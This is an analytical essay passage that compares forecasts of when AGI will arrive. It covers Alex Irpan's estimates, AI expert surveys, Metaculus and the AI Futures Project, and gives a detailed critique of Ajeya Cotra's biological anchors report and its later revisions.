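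The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is at the other extreme. Its member Daniel Kokotajlo gave AGI a 39% chance before 2030 in the LessWrong thread. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

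Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extrapolated several trends. The trend in the quality of AI systems' research judgement pointed to a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, while the trend in Anthropic staff's reports of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their forecasting model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

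The speed of this change is a reason for caution. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 times by November. They have not worked out why the model was wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of between 1.3 and 3 times.

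A superhuman AI researcher is also a long way from Irpan's AGI, because it does only one occupation, and one unusually well suited to AI training. Wiblin pointed out in July that AI companies can automatically check whether code works, so they can train models on huge numbers of attempts. Messier work gives much less feedback, and he thought important parts of AI research could lag behind coding by many years. Lifland and colleagues expect a short lag because they think superhuman AI researchers would accelerate everything else. Most of the gap between their dates and Irpan's depends on the length of this lag.

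### The forecasts side by side

The surveys and Irpan give 10% dates. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute give 25% dates, which appear in brackets.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | 2015 | AGI, 95% of valuable work | 2045 | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | HLMI, every task | 2025 | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Every occupation | 2036 | 2138 |
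| Irpan | August 2020 | AGI, 95% of valuable work | 2035 | 2045 |
| Metaculus, in Astral Codex Ten | February 2021 | Weakly general AI | not given | 2036 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | HLMI, every task | 2029 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | Every occupation | 2050 | 2164 |
| Metaculus, in The Decoder | 2023 | Weakly general AI | not given | January 2026 |
| Metaculus, in The Decoder | 2023 | General AI | not given | October 2031 |
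| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | HLMI, every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |
| Irpan | January 2024 | AGI, 95% of valuable work | 2028 | 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work only, if it comes before 2100 | (25% by 2039) | 2050 |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | Weakly general AI | (25% by September 2026) | September 2027 |
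| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | General AI | (25% by March 2028) | November 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | not given | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | not given | about the end of 2027 (35–65% before 2028) |

The rows are forecasts of at least seven different events, so the gap between any two dates reflects both real disagreement and different definitions. The two rows for each survey show how large the effect of definitions can be, because the respondents come from the same population and the two events should be almost the same.

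The table also doesn't show how much individuals disagree. The 2047 date is the midpoint of an average of very different curves. Some respondents wrote "never" when asked for a year, which Grace and colleagues entered as 100 million years. People who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the others, while citation counts and years in the field made no significant difference. Only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date, and 44% thought they disagreed "not much", so many must have underestimated their disagreement, given how widely the answers varied.

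Irpan's 2024 curve is nearly as wide as the survey average, which is unusual for one person's forecast. His 10% and 50% dates are 17 years apart, compared with 20 years for the survey.

Among the 2026 forecasts, his 50% date is earlier than those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters and later than all the others. It is about fifteen years later than the Metaculus median for general AI, and the gap with the AI Futures Project's dates is even larger. His 10% by 2028 now looks low compared with either group's forecasts. Metaculus forecasters give a 25% chance of general AI by March 2028, and the AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance of its top-expert AI before 2028 begins. Both events are easier to reach than his AGI in one important respect, because neither requires AI to do most of the world's physical work. But this explains the whole difference in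 probabilities only if one is very confident that robotics will advance slowly.

His figures are also nearly three years old. If the 10% is spread evenly from the start of 2024 to the end of 2028, about 6 of the 10 percentage points cover time that has already passed without AGI. Excluding that time, his forecast now implies a 4/94, or about 4%, chance of AGI by the end of 2028, and a 44/94, or about 47%, chance by 2045. This calculation lowers both probabilities with every year that passes without AGI, but it ignores everything else that happened in those years. His remark in August 2026 that AI showed no obvious signs of slowing down suggests that he would not lower his forecasts.

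## How do his forecasts compare with Cotra's biological anchors report?

In September 2020, a month after Irpan's first post, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, shared her *Draft report on AI timelines*. Its dates were similar to Irpan's, but its method was completely different, and it came with a quantitative model whose inputs readers could change. Cotra forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the report in *Biological Anchors* (2022), thought TAI would probably require an AI about as smart as a human.

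Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train such a system, and when somebody would be able and willing to buy that much. Nobody had trained one, so she estimated the compute needed from biological quantities, which are the "anchors" in the report's usual name.

### How much compute would it take?

Most of the anchors start from the human brain. Cotra estimated that matching its work would take between 10^13 and 10^16 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second, with a median of 10^15. She then guessed that a model built with 2020 methods would need ten times more. As one check, she compared existing models with animals. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, used about as much compute as a bee's brain and seemed to her about as sophisticated as a bee.

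A model that runs on 10^16 FLOP per second would have roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters. To estimate how much data it would need, Cotra used the two scaling studies that Irpan had found in conflict. She gave more weight to Kaplan's because it measured the data needed to reach a target accuracy. She estimated that the data needed grows as model size to the power 0.8, which gave about 10^13 training examples for this model. At that rate, a model ten times larger needs about six times as much data, near the bottom of Irpan's range of 4 to 50 times.

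If each example lasts one second, training takes about 10^16 × 10^13 = 10^29 FLOP. Cotra worked with whole probability distributions instead of medians, and her distribution for training compute centred on 10^30 FLOP.

But an example may last much longer than a second. Feedback on a next-word prediction is immediate, while feedback on research might take months. Cotra called this delay the effective horizon, and it was her most uncertain input. She split it into three ranges, added three other anchors, and weighted each of the six by the probability that it describes the route to TAI that takes the least computation.

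| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 1,000 to 1 million seconds (12 days) | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after 1 million to 1 billion seconds (32 years) | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has information, feedback after 1 to 32 years | 10% |
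| Lifetime | Compute a brain uses in 32 years (about 10^24 FLOP), adjusted upwards | 5% |
| Evolution | Compute used by all animal brains over evolution (about 10^41 FLOP) | 10% |
| None of these | No anchor is enough | 10% |

### When could somebody afford it?

In Cotra's model, three trends close the gap between the compute TAI needs and the compute someone will pay for. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit, and that a dollar would buy twice as much compute every 2.5 years, starting from 10^17 FLOP in 2020. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and its cost to double every two years after that, until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

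With a horizon of 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours), in the middle of the medium range, training with 2020 algorithms needs 30,000 × 10^30 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP. The table assumes that this requirement halves every 2.5 years and that American GDP grows by 3% a year from $21 trillion in 2020.

| Year | FLOP required | FLOP per dollar | Largest training budget | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
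| 2025 | 7.5 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2035 | 4.7 × 10^32 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 |
| 2040 | 1.2 × 10^32 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $181 billion | 4.6 × 10^30 |
| 2045 | 2.9 × 10^31 | 1.0 × 10^20 | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10^31 |

The affordable amount of compute first exceeds the requirement in 2045. This matches Irpan's median only by coincidence, since the year depends heavily on the horizon. A horizon of 30 seconds gives 2036, and one of 30 million seconds (almost a year) gives 2057.

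Cotra did this for the whole distribution, so the probability for any year is the share of it below the amount somebody could afford that year. That probability passes 50% in 2052. She rounded this to 2050 for TAI itself, guessing that possible delays (missing data, unreliable models, regulation) would roughly balance possible shortcuts, such as a model that is poor at some human skills but superhuman at the ones that matter. She thought a reasonable person's median could be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

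### How close were the two forecasts?

Cotra gave TAI about a 15% chance by 2036. Irpan gave AGI a 10% chance by 2035, which implies about 14% by 2036 if his probability is spread evenly between his dates, so the two forecasts are practically the same until then. His median of 2045 is five years earlier than hers, and the gap widens later. Cotra reached 60% only around 2064, when Irpan's figures imply about 80%. Her weights could hardly have produced his 90% by 2070, since she put 10% on none of the anchors being enough and another 10% on the evolution anchor, which requires by far the most compute.

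Their different definitions make the disagreement larger. Cotra had in mind a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. Irpan's AGI must also do physical work, so one would expect it to arrive later than her TAI, but he forecasts it five years earlier.

The forecasts are also not fully independent. Irpan thanked Cotra and eight others for feedback on drafts of his post, and by then she had done most of the work on her report. Her comments aren't public and may have had no effect on his dates, but the agreement over the 2030s shouldn't count as two separate findings.

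### Does his objection apply to her report?

Irpan wrote in that post that he disliked arguments where people "make up a compute estimate of the human brain", extend Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips), and announce that AGI will arrive when the lines cross. He thought such arguments oversimplified the discussion. He didn't name anyone and said he would rather not go into his reasons.

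Much of this applies to Cotra's report. Anchors that carry 80% of her weight start from the compute of human or animal brains, and her dates come from where projected lines cross. The step from a brain to a model was largely a guess, and the Chinchilla results show how much depends on it. They pushed her forecast later because she had set the model's size by reference to the brain, and they implied that a model of that size should train on more data than she had assumed. One reader found this perverse, and it is, unless the brain really is a guide to how large the model has to be. A more efficient way to train models should bring AGI closer if it has any effect.

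The complaint about Moore's law mostly doesn't apply to Cotra's report, because chips are only one of her three trends. In the worked example, chips contribute 8 of the roughly 25 doublings between 2025 and 2045, better algorithms contribute another 8, and rising budgets contribute almost 9. Chips and budgets together make up about two-thirds of the total, very close to the 65% of progress that Irpan attributed to compute. It would also be unfair for him to accuse her of false precision, because her estimates of the compute required range from less than 10^30 FLOP to 10^41.

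Irpan worried about labelled data, whereas Cotra assumed that data would cost little compared with compute. In a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, a LessWrong user argued that anybody who thinks data is the bottleneck can still use her framework by raising the requirement for 2020 and replacing the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. This is true, but it makes the framework less informative, because the answer would then depend on how much data is enough and how fast people can gather it, and the framework doesn't help estimate either.

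Irpan's forecasts have a similar gap, though. If compute drives most of the progress, the date of AGI depends on how much compute is enough. Irpan rejected Cotra's kind of estimate, which is based on the brain and may or may not be sound, but he didn't offer another.

### How did the forecasts change?

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. The table compares her dates with Irpan's, again spreading his probability evenly.

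| Chance by | Irpan, 2020 | Cotra, 2020 | Cotra, 2022 | Irpan, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 7% | not given | 15% | 14% |
| 2036 | 14% | 15% | 35% | 28% |
| 2040 | 30% | not given | 50% | 38% |
| 2050 | 58% | about 50% | 60% | 58% |

Her main reason was that she had originally pictured AI that could automate science in general, but now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems would soon learn to do the rest. Such systems could also train on short tasks, since they would mainly write code and wouldn't need to pick up unfamiliar skills quickly. So she gave more weight to short horizons, including the possibility that a scaled-up language model would be enough. She expected profitable AI to attract more research money, and she noted that deep learning could have stalled in those two years but hadn't. She had also underestimated how much compute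 a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. Correcting that alone moves the worked example from 2045 to 2042.

Cotra also saw some evidence on the other side. A few months before ChatGPT was released, she was surprised that companies hadn't done more to commercialise language models, which made the models seem a little less impressive to her.

Cotra said most of her changes came from thinking and talking to people rather than from events, while Irpan's 2024 changes came mostly from events. He also had less room to change his mind the way she did, because a system that automates AI research might count as transformative for what it leads to, but that alone doesn't make it AGI by his definition.

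Readers complained about the shape of Cotra's curve, as they had about Irpan's. It rises by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by one point a year until 2050. Cotra replied that spending on training was growing too fast to last, so if the boom didn't produce TAI, progress would then slow. A reader answered that she would have to be very sure when the boom would end for the yearly rise to drop exactly in 2040. That's fair, but Cotra had a reason for the slowdown, while Irpan never gave one for the jump at 2035 in his 2020 forecast.

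In November 2023, Cotra estimated that AI would be able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs in 13 years, or about 2036. Two months later, Irpan kept his median at 2045. Her 99% threshold is stricter than his 95%, but remote jobs involve no physical work, so the nine-year gap is partly due to the extra time needed for robotics.

By 2026, Cotra had joined METR. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January forecasts for software already looked much too conservative. She had expected that by December, AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. One model had reached about 12 hours by February, and her new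 guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours. She kept her 10% estimate for full automation in 2026, and thought it much more likely within three to five years.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, then responded to METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. She reasoned that AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, research speed grows only with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms that fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She raised the figure to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

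Cotra wrote that if the acceleration feeds on itself, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, took her use of "naively" elsewhere in the post as an admission that the argument is oversimplified. It would be wrong to record 2027 as her median. But her argument now relied on measurements of AI research and did not use the compute of the human brain.

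### What did the report get wrong?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander argued that Cotra had been right about almost everything except the date. Scaling kept working, progress was fairly smooth, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. But she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about three. Effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it) therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

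Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two or three years because researchers can optimize directly for a benchmark but not for transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 image classifier was by then an easy task.

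In the worked example, using the 16-month figure without Cotra's adjustment moves the date from 2045 to 2039. A threefold gain every year moves it to 2036 with the highest ceiling she allowed on such gains, and to 2033 with no ceiling. In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson extended her model to let AI speed up its own development, and got a median of 2043. In 2025, John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030.

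*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, argues that the report's method was unsound, and that the problem wasn't just one bad number. A chain of rough guesses can work if each is wrong by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, but not if the forecaster doesn't understand one of the quantities at all. The reply's main example is the evolution anchor, which gets more than 90% of its compute from nematode worms, whose individual nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how humans evolved.

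Alexander responded to such worries by saying that the extreme anchors cancel out, leaving the sensible ones in the middle. I don't think that is very reassuring, because a thousandfold change in the horizon moves the forecast in the worked example by 9 to 12 years, about as much as the mistake over algorithms does.

Cotra's judgement of what was plausible also affected the result. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5% because it implied that TAI was already possible or very close, which seemed unlikely to her in 2020. One reader of the retrospective suspected that if she had got algorithms right, she would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander thought this unlikely, because she had hardly any other research on algorithms to choose from. Nobody can settle that now, but a model with so many subjective inputs is closer to Irpan's gut feeling than it looks.

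Cotra's model did not do clearly better than Irpan's intuition. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander considered current in 2026, and Irpan's 2020 figures give about 7% by 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had pointed out that Cotra was overconfident partly because she used single values instead of ranges for the rates at which chips and algorithms improve. Irpan's forecast was also too narrow, even though he had widened it in 2020.

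The model's advantage is that Crox could find the mistake and calculate its effect. Irpan's 2045 date can't be recalculated in this way. The closest thing he gives to a checkable input is his split between compute and ideas, which he moved from 65% compute to 80% in 2024. On a log scale, compute accounts for about 54% of the measured growth in effective compute and algorithms for 46%. This suggests he moved the split in the wrong direction, although making a known method more efficient is not quite the same as having one of the new ideas he thought AGI might need.

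Irpan expected ideas to come slowly because they depend on the number of researchers, but that is less true if AI does much of the research. In February, Alexander wrote that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development. By November, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that, if METR's estimate was right, AI was already speeding up AI research much more than he had expected. The estimate covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if the estimate holds up, the part of Irpan's forecast that most needs revising is the slower of his two paths, which depends on people finding the missing ideas.
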